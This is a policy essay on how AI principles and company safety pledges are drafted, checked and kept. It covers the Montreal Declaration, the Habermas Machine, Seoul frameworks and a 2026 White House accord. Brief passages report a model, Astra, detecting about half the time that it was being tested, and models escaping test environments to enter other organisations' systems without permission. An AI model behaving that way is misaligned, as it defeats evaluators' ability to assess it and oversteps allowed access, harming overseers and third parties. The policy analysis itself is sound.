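In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people settle what to do, or accept a fairly modest principle, without settling the deeper theory. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both insist that a human doctor confirm a decision to withdraw treatment, one because of the patient's dignity and the other because machines make mistakes. Sunstein also describes the reverse, where people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Drafters of AI principles can easily mistake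 one kind of agreement for the other, but they can find out which they have by asking participants about particular cases before the vote. The text doesn't need to give a reason if everyone agrees about the patient, but if everyone supports "human dignity" and half of them would let the machine decide, adopting the principle only postpones the argument.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, described a more demanding kind of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In an overlapping consensus, people with different religious and moral beliefs support the same political principles, each for moral reasons. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. People could sign the same declaration under either kind of agreement. One company may support safety tests because its directors think endangering the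 public is wrong, and another because it is behind its rivals and wants them to slow down. The second company would have a reason to change its mind as soon as it took the lead.

### Keeping the text open to revision

The Oxford Oath, a set of promises for people who work on AI, has two openings, so its drafters did not have to choose between religious and secular reasons. A person may take the oath "in the presence of God" or "in the light of truth and my conscience", and the promises that follow are the same, according to the *Oxford Oath and open letter text* from the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI). Christian academics began the work after engineers showed interest, and they spent a year in round-table discussions with scientists, philosophers and others, according to OCTAI's *Methodology*. An invitation-only workshop in September 2025 was meant to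 produce the first version. OCTAI then took comments from industry and the public for several months.

OCTAI keeps the oath on GitHub, a website where programmers share and revise files. According to OCTAI's *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners*, anyone can raise an objection there, or copy the text, edit it and ask OCTAI to adopt the edit. This leaves a public record of the proposals, which none of the other procedures provides automatically. But OCTAI still decides what to accept, and software engineers will find GitHub much easier to use than nurses or lorry drivers will.

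An open text also makes it unclear what people have signed. OCTAI partly avoids this by collecting signatures on a separate letter, the *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, while it continues to edit the oath. One copy of the letter lists 97 confirmed signatories. Drafters who want people to sign the changing text itself should number and date each version and ask signatories to sign again after any substantial change, because otherwise a company could be listed under a promise it never saw.

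### Consulting citizens in Montreal

In November 2017 the Université de Montréal launched a preliminary declaration in which experts proposed principles based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. More than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people then discussed these principles, mostly in workshops in Quebec. The university's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes how facilitators gave groups of five to eight people stories set in 2025. In one story, which people could discuss without knowing how a neural network works, a couple's smart fridge and watches send data about their meals and sleep to their health insurer. The group asked whether the premium would go up if the family ate burgers and chips, and then proposed an overhaul of consumer protection law.

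The workshops appear to have changed the text a good deal. Participants had used "justice" for both discrimination and economic inequality, and the report on the Montréal Declaration (2018) suggested that these could become two principles. In the final declaration, a single principle on equity covers both, and a separate one protects social and cultural diversity. Participants' concerns about AI's reliability and environmental effects led to principles on prudence and sustainable development. The final text has ten principles and, according to CIDOB's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, more than 2,200 individuals and over 200 organisations have signed it. Most of the individual signatories therefore cannot have attended the workshops.

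A team of academics, rather than the participants, wrote the final wording. The team included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, who also ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. Most participants had insisted that humans make the final decision on fundamental issues. The declaration requires this for decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation, but only "where time and circumstance permit". The exception may be sensible, since a car's emergency brake cannot wait for a person's approval, but a company could also use the exception to excuse many automated decisions. Organisers of a consultation can make it more convincing by publishing the draft and the final text side by side, with a reason for each change.

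The organisers also influenced the result through the stories they chose. These covered areas where people use AI: education, health, cities, justice and work. None of the ten principles deals with a race between the companies that build AI.

### Letting a language model draft the statement

A team that has to summarise hundreds of comments may favour the ones it agrees with. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that tested whether a language model could do better. The system was called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Small groups in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each participant privately wrote a short opinion. One model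 wrote many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings as if they were votes. The participants then ranked a set of statements themselves, criticised the winner in writing and ranked a revised set.

To compare the machine with humans, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, who also couldn't revise their statements after criticism. The machine wrote more (about 126 words against 105), but people still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative.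 The judges saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although in their one-page summary the researchers claim better ratings for fairness.

After a round of criticism, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might simply have liked the version they had worked on, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people, in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. The groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher. Discussion through the machine also increased agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, by about eight points on average. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read one another's opinions. But when human mediators did better than the machine, their groups seem to have moved closer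 in a similar way, so the cause may be private mediation rather than AI.

The machine's statements reflected minority views fairly well. People with those views made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Participants' own opinions, however, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but the results were similar for 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity and other respects.

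No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) is by many of the same people and mainly discusses the original results. It reports that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success, and notes that organisers could change the election's rules to give minorities more weight. Choosing these rules is much like choosing voting rules at a conference, except that participants may not notice that somebody has made the choice.

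Evidence about other systems is less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarise 1,000 opinions on American tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. Every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority opinion than at representing everyone else. It is therefore risky to assume that an ordinary chatbot could summarise a public consultation fairly. This does not refute the results for the Habermas Machine, which had extra training and worked with about five people at a time.

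Philosophers have objected to the goal itself. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces. According to the summary of his argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas never held that people should organise their discussions around reaching consensus, which the designers trained the machine to find. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives humans a secondary role. The participants wrote every opinion and criticism and chose the winning statements. But they never spoke to each other, and Tessler and colleagues accept that participants may have missed the chance to build relationships. For companies that distrust each other, getting to know their rivals' staff may be worth as much as the wording.

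Unlike a company's lawyer, the participants also had nothing to lose by endorsing a statement. A lawyer may exaggerate her objections to move the compromise closer to what she wants. Such a system would be safest to use on a single clause that the human drafters have already failed to agree on. Each participant would submit an opinion privately, the system would offer several wordings, and a human editor would take responsibility for the final one. The organisers would still have to decide whose model to use, because OpenAI and Anthropic might not want Google's model to draft their promises.

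## Writing principles that can be checked

Most published AI principles are written so that no signatory could ever break them. They share a small vocabulary, and people attach very different demands to the same words. A conference vote or a year of committee revision may not fix this.

### What AI declarations contain

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of AI guidelines that companies, governments and other bodies had published by April 2019. They found the documents through existing lists, Google searches and the references in each document. One researcher assigned 3,457 labels to relevant passages without using a fixed list of themes. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 labels about ethical principles into 11 groups. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency came closest, appearing in 73, followed by justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility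 in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in six.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorted the principles in 36 prominent documents into eight themes. According to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), fairness appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97 per cent, and human control of technology in 69 per cent.

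Corrêa and colleagues read 200 documents from 37 countries, in five languages. Each member of the team coded a share of the documents, starting from a list of principles in earlier studies. One person then reviewed all the coding, which made it more consistent but more dependent on that person's judgement. Of the 17 groups of principles that resulted, the most common were much the same as in the smaller studies, plus reliability and safety, which appeared in 78 per cent of the documents. Almost all the documents (98 per cent) contained guidelines without legal force, and only 2 per cent offered practical tools for carrying out the principles.

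Nearly two-thirds of these 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT made chatbots popular. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* includes official texts from as late as 2024, but the vocabulary has hardly changed. Transparency appears in 14 of its 15 lists and accountability in 13, but only three include a way for people to challenge a decision. The lists are mostly headings, so a few of the full texts may well provide for appeals.

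The documents seem to agree less on what their principles require than on the principles themselves. Jobin and colleagues found that transparency in some documents means developers publishing their source code, while in others it means disclosing how they use data, what their systems cannot do or how much they have invested in AI. Data-protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, whereas companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues also found that the stated beneficiaries of AI range from a company's customers to "all sentient creatures".

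Corrêa and colleagues give similar examples for fairness. In a paper by the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for everyone, but in a set of principles from New Zealand it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A hiring tool that only a few large employers can afford might meet the New Zealand definition but not the Internet Society's. Most documents hold developers accountable for their systems, but some extend accountability to users and even to algorithms, although algorithms cannot be sued.

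Few drafters ask for anything an outsider could inspect. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared about 20 prominent guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and found that only four called for the certification of AI products.

### Whether agreement on words is worth having

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that lists of AI principles hide political and ethical disagreements. People with different political and philosophical beliefs can sincerely disagree about what "fairness" or "dignity" means, and they discover the conflict only when somebody has to turn the word into a requirement. Suppose two banks sign a principle on fair lending. One wants a credit score to mean the same risk of default for every ethnic group, and the other wants its model to make mistakes equally often in every group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish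 Raghavan proved in 2016 that a model cannot generally do both if the groups default at different rates, so at least one bank would have to give up its definition of fairness to meet a shared requirement.

Mittelstadt also compares AI development with medicine, from which AI ethics borrowed much of its approach. Doctors broadly share the aim of making patients well, and they have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and boards that can punish negligence. AI developers have little of this, and companies owe their main legal duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt notes that even in hospitals, doctors rarely consult high-level principles when they treat a patient and rely instead on institutional policies and earlier cases. The American Medical Association's code dealt only with professional conduct in 1847 and is now highly detailed. Doctors revised their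 standards after many failures, including the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated.

Other researchers reply that specific rules need a general principle to start from. *From What to How* (2019) calls the consensus on principles fragile, but argues that people would find it harder to design AI systems together without a common framework. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) says principles give developers a shared vocabulary and a starting point for considering a particular system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) recommends that a company's internal auditors list the ways a system could violate the company's declared principles, and check the system for those violations before anyone deploys it.

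The reply is persuasive about the order of work, but it does not show that anyone then writes the specific rules. In medicine that work took more than a century, and the profession had institutions to do it. Mittelstadt also points out that people can support a principle without supporting the rules derived from it. Everyone may agree that AI should not harm people, for instance, and still disagree about whether a month of outside testing is reasonable. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many AI ethicists now consider a focus on high-level principles insufficient at best.

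### An experiment with a code of ethics

Publishing principles could still be useful if people made better decisions after reading them. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the code of the ACM, an international association of computing professionals. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical problems at work and asked how they would respond. Some participants were told to consider the code, but the researchers observed no effect on their answers compared with a control group that was not.

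This is one experiment, and with 168 people it could have missed a small effect. The participants made hypothetical choices with no consequences for themselves, and some may have given the ethical answer whether or not they had read the code. The experiment also tested individuals who had just read a general code, not companies that had signed a specific promise with a deadline and an inspector. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that sending a company's engineers a list of principles will change how they behave.

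### The parts of a checkable commitment

An outsider can tell whether a commitment has been kept or broken if its wording specifies who will do what, the threshold they must meet, the date, what evidence will be published, and what happens after a breach.

The actor in a principle has to be a party that critics can name. At Bletchley, governments encouraged "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans, so no particular company was at fault if it stayed silent. The verb should describe something other people can observe, such as publishing a result or giving an evaluator access. The Dumfries House text requires developers to address the unintended consequences of AI, including "potential existential risks", according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. A company could claim to have done this by holding a seminar. The object is what the verb applies to, such as every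 model a company sells or only its largest.

A threshold sets the point at which a duty begins or a test result becomes unacceptable. Without one, a company can keep its promise to test a model even if it finds the model dangerous and sells it anyway. Dates are rare in AI declarations, although the companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 accepted some.

Evidence is most convincing when it comes from someone other than the party that made the promise. The wording should treat missing evidence as a breach, because otherwise a company with something to hide does best by publishing nothing. The consequence of a breach can be as mild as removing a name from a list, as long as someone is responsible for doing so.

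Some promises work without all seven parts. For example, South Korea promised at Bletchley to co-host a summit, and nobody needed a published report to check whether it did.

### "Should", "will", "aim to" and "where appropriate"

The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, gives words such as "must" and "should" fixed meanings. In a 1997 memo by Scott Bradner, "must" marks an absolute requirement, while "should" lets engineers depart from a rule if they have a valid reason and have weighed the consequences. AI declarations usually don't define these words, so one signatory can read "should" as a duty and another as advice.

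Diplomats take the difference between "shall" and "should" seriously. In the last hours of the Paris climate talks in December 2015, American negotiators noticed that a sentence about rich countries' emission cuts contained "shall" where they had expected "should". "Shall" would have made the cuts a legal obligation, which the US Senate would probably have had to approve. The Americans refused to accept it, and the French hosts changed the word as if correcting a typing error.

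Suppose a company signs a declaration about publishing its safety tests and then publishes none for a year. If it agreed that developers "should" publish their tests, critics can complain that it ignored a recommendation. If it agreed that signatories "will" publish them, it has broken its word. If it agreed only to "aim to" publish them, it can answer that it tried, and outsiders cannot easily find out how hard. If it agreed to publish them "where appropriate", it can answer that publication was never appropriate.

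Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety* reproduces the full text, which uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. In one passage the governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, which commits them to understanding the risks but lets them decide whether to act. In the UK government's copy, countries also agree that they "should consider the importance" of regulation that favours innovation, which they could do without taking any action.

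Exceptions are sometimes necessary, since a full report on how a model hacks into power stations would help criminals. Drafters can keep the exception but let someone other than the signatory decide when it applies. "The company will publish the results unless the evaluator finds that they would help attackers" can still be checked, because the evaluator has either made that finding or not.

### Rewriting one principle in three steps

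One of the ten Dumfries House Principles is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. The heading settles none of the seven things, and nobody has much reason to reject it. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) recommends prudence, by which it means outside audits, monitoring and testing, and treats human extinction as unlikely. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence could also call the ban prudent.

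The word is just as elastic when people apply it to a single company. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. She adds that testers later told the company they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that it released the model anyway. OpenAI's supporters could call it prudent because it paused, while its critics could point to the release. Gibson reported that OpenAI's George Osborne used a similar phrase at the launch, "safety sets the pace of progress". Ditchley wants companies and governments to judge their own choices against the principles, according to Constantin, but few companies will judge themselves imprudent.

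The first step is to name an actor, a verb and an object. The text under the Dumfries House headings already does about this much, since it reportedly mentions rigorous tests before companies deploy new models.

> Companies that develop frontier models will test each new model for dangerous capabilities before they release it.

Most developers could sign this sentence, because they would choose the tests themselves and could release the model whatever the tests found. A company that only sells chips could sign it without changing what it does. Campaigners are the most likely to refuse, and may object that the sentence permits a company to release anything it has tested.

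The second step adds an independent evaluator and some thresholds.

> Each signatory will give an independent evaluator at least 30 days' access to every model it trains with more than 10^26 operations, before anyone else outside the company can use the model. The signatory will not release a model that, with its safeguards switched on, completes more than a fifth of the evaluator's cyber-attack exercises without human help.

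The first figure is the number of calculations used to train a model, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses it to define which models the law covers. The 30 days and the fifth are only illustrations, and drafters would need expert advice to set them.

Developers now have reasons to refuse. A company whose newest model is close to the limit could lose months of sales, while one that is well behind might gladly sign in the hope that the promise slows the leader down. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, and an unconditional "will not release" would remove that option. OpenAI might accept a commitment that takes effect only if its rivals make the same promise. Some evaluators may also object, because they want to test a model without its safeguards, which a thief could remove.

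The third step supplies the date, the evidence and the consequence.

> From 1 March 2027, each signatory will give an independent evaluator at least 30 days' access to every model it trains with more than 10^26 operations, before anyone else outside the company can use the model. It will not release a model that, with its safeguards switched on, completes more than a fifth of the evaluator's cyber-attack exercises without human help. Within seven days of each release, the evaluator will publish the date its access began and the model's score. If the evaluator does not publish this information, the signatory has broken this commitment. The convener will announce every breach and remove the company from the list of signatories for a year.

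Suppose a signatory releases a model on 10 June, and the evaluator states that its access began on 20 May. The evaluator had 21 days instead of 30, so the signatory has broken its promise. A journalist or the compiler of a scorecard could work this out without knowing anything about AI.

This version would probably lose more signatories. A company's lawyers may object to the exact figures because they would make a deception case easier to prove. Evaluators who depend on companies for access may not want to publish an embarrassing score, and a government evaluator may prefer to keep a model's hacking ability secret. Ditchley, the convener, could also refuse, because it would have to expel companies it had invited.

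The final wording still has gaps, and a company could follow it exactly and still release a dangerous model. The commitment covers only hacking and does not address damage a model causes inside the company before release. Signatories would also have to declare how much computing they used, which outsiders cannot easily confirm. A good score might not mean much either, because Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, according to Rodriguez.

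### Two existing clauses on testing

The Pro-Human AI Declaration and a September 2026 statement by national leaders both call for testing before deployment. The declaration's clause, in the Future of Life Institute's text, applies to chatbots: "Like drugs, chatbots must undergo pre-deployment testing" for several harms to mental health. The leaders' statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls on companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. The leaders of Norway and Finland head its list of 22 names, which includes the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore but not those of the United States, China or Britain.

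| Part | Pro-Human clause | Finnish-Norwegian clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody named | Companies, none of which signed |
| Verb | "Must undergo" testing | "Develop" protocols |
| Object | Chatbots, tested for suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness, escalating crises and "other known harms" | Testing and independent evaluation of frontier models |
| Threshold | None | None, although evaluators should have "sufficient access" |
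| Date | Before deployment, with no starting date | Before deployment, with no starting date |
| Evidence | None | "Transparent" protocols, with no list of what to publish |
| After a breach | Nothing in the clause | Nothing |

The Pro-Human clause is clearer about what to test, because a researcher could already design a test for suicidal thoughts. But the comparison with drugs is incomplete, because a drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine after reading the trial results, while the clause sets no result that would keep a chatbot off the market. Elsewhere, the declaration demands criminal penalties for some executives, including those responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Its organisers want legislation, so they can expect lawmakers to supply the missing parts.

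The Finnish-Norwegian clause is better on who should act and on the need for outside evaluators. Its weakness is the word "mandatory", since a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors. A parliament can, but the signatories, most of whom lead governments, gave this task to the companies. For themselves they chose to "further develop and coordinate" standards and to "explore" creating an international institution, which a government could do by sending an official to a meeting.

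### When vagueness is worth its price

Drafters may have good reasons to leave a word undefined. A precise rule about AI can go out of date quickly. If engineers learn to train an equally capable model with half the calculations, that model may fall below the 10^26 limit, but "frontier model" would still cover it. Users also need different things from the same principle, since a patient and a bank regulator will not want the same explanation of a decision. Mittelstadt accepts that ambiguity can, at best, let people adapt a principle to its setting.

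Vague wording may also be the only way to agree on a text. In November 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", and governments have argued ever since about how many it meant. Yet the resolution became a basis for the 1979 peace treaty between Israel and Egypt. The vague wording was useful because the two governments later negotiated the details for the land between them.

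A vague principle on AI is easiest to defend when someone other than the signatories has the authority to interpret it later, or when the signatories have set a date to settle the details together. It is a poor choice when other people have to rely on it immediately. For example, a developer deciding whether to delay its model by a month will learn nothing useful from a rival's endorsement of prudence.

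Drafters could vary the level of precision within the document by keeping the general principle in the main text and putting the figures and dates in an annex that a named group revises every year. Companies could sign the principle with or without the annex, and the published list of signatories would show which had accepted both.

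## What AI companies' pledges have delivered

Governments have persuaded AI companies to make joint pledges several times since 2023, and some companies have added their own. Few of these pledges had all the parts of a checkable commitment, so people who later tried to check them had to decide what would count as keeping them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief could use them to run a copy. In addition, they agreed to reward outsiders who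 report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on each model, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that the commitments lacked details on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so it would not have applied to a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one.

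The government set up no system for checking whether companies kept these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned 30 short passages from the text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two of the researchers answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Companies earned 53 per cent of the points on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

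| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score in the table is inflated because companies that make no sound or image models received the points anyway. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent, still the highest result. On protecting weights, the area with the lowest score, Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in their text but full marks in their table. With a zero, the average for that area falls to 17 per cent, the figure in the paper's abstract. Protecting weights remains the weakest area either way, and the overall average changes by less than a point.

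A company got no point if the researchers found no evidence, but only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that published little about it would therefore score badly on security. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing too much about how a company guards its model weights could help thieves. Their method can also overstate compliance. A company could earn a point by describing a security programme that works poorly, and Meta earned one for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53 per cent figure measures how much the companies documented, and their real compliance may have been higher or lower.

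It is even harder to tell what the pledge changed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* likewise found it unclear whether the companies had acted only because of the pledge. When FedScoop asked all 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their promises under President Trump, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

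### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses its most capable models for severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and describe what the company would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. Four more companies signed later.

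This pledge required the companies to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit in France, as the law firm Freshfields explains. That summit opened on 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the testing organisation METR compiled shortly afterwards, lists 11 companies with a published policy. Ten of them were among the original 16, although one of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft.

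Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge did not cause those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, within about a week of the deadline. Six companies from three countries are unlikely to have chosen that timing independently. This is probably the best evidence that a joint AI pledge has made companies do something they would otherwise have done later or not at all.

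The deadline had much less effect on the companies that missed it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only Nvidia had joined the list of companies with a framework by December 2025, bringing the total to 12 out of 20. The eight without one were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

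Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, which had published nothing, but also Meta and xAI, which had each published a document. xAI's was a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would finish the document within three months, missed that date, and published a full version in August 2025.

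In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, and it had labelled the March version experimental. The Seoul text promises transparency but sets no deadline for publishing the results of tests on a particular model, so neither side could prove its case from the wording.

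The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is even harder to enforce, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. OpenAI released Astra after testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. The release would have broken the promise only if OpenAI itself had decided that the remaining risk was intolerable.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, carried out the most detailed recent assessment of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 on how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them, using 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All the scores were low. The researchers acknowledge that this may be natural in a young field, since the other industries have had decades to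 practise. More damagingly, they found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company will decide or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word. The Seoul pledge prompted at most nine of its 20 signatories to write a framework, and those frameworks do little to constrain the companies' decisions.

### The Munich accord on elections

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The number later rose to 27. The signatories included companies that make AI models, such as OpenAI and Google, and platforms where AI content spreads, such as TikTok and X. Their commitments included developing tools for tracing AI-generated content and telling the public what they were doing. They promised only that platforms would "seek to" detect deceptive fakes of candidates and officials and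 "seek to appropriately address" them.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, reviewed the results a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*. Companies had reported work on several promises, but the accord did not require regular progress reports, set measures of success or provide for independent checks. The Brennan Center therefore had to rely largely on what companies chose to disclose, much as Wang and colleagues did.

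Some of those disclosures include figures that do not measure what the accord achieved. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American presidential candidates in the month before the election, but the company had a rule against images of real politicians before it signed the accord. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated, but that figure excludes content they did not examine.

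Deepfakes did not decide any major election in 2024, despite widespread fears, but the accord may have had little to do with it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. If forgers had little need for AI, harmful deepfakes might have been rare even without any action by the companies.

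### Promises that Google and Anthropic withdrew

A company can also avoid keeping a promise by changing it. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

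Google's AI principles appear to have influenced its decisions for a while. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Few companies have cited an AI principle as a reason for not pursuing a contract that large. But Google also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

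Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was now a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A weapons contract, which the old wording ruled out, could satisfy both promises.

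Anthropic dropped a promise that was central to its reputation. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of the kind that the Seoul signatories later promised to write, the company had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

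Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that it made little sense for Anthropic to be bound by a unilateral promise while competitors raced ahead. According to the policy, if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument, and a company convinced by it may be right to change its mind openly rather than break its word in secret. But competition was just as predictable in 2023, when Anthropic presented its promise to pause as a reason to trust the company. The new position is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for companies with strong rivals.

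Google and Anthropic each changed their promises without needing anyone else's consent. Employees who had joined Google because of the weapons clause could object or resign. A joint declaration could make withdrawal harder by requiring several months' notice and a published reason. This would at least give staff and customers time to react before the old promise lapses.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

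On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agreement followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

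The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They can commit their companies, which most of the guests at Dumfries House probably could not do. Several other leaders, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul ones.

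The text fits on one page and commits each company to four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and controls that keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets any problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
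- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

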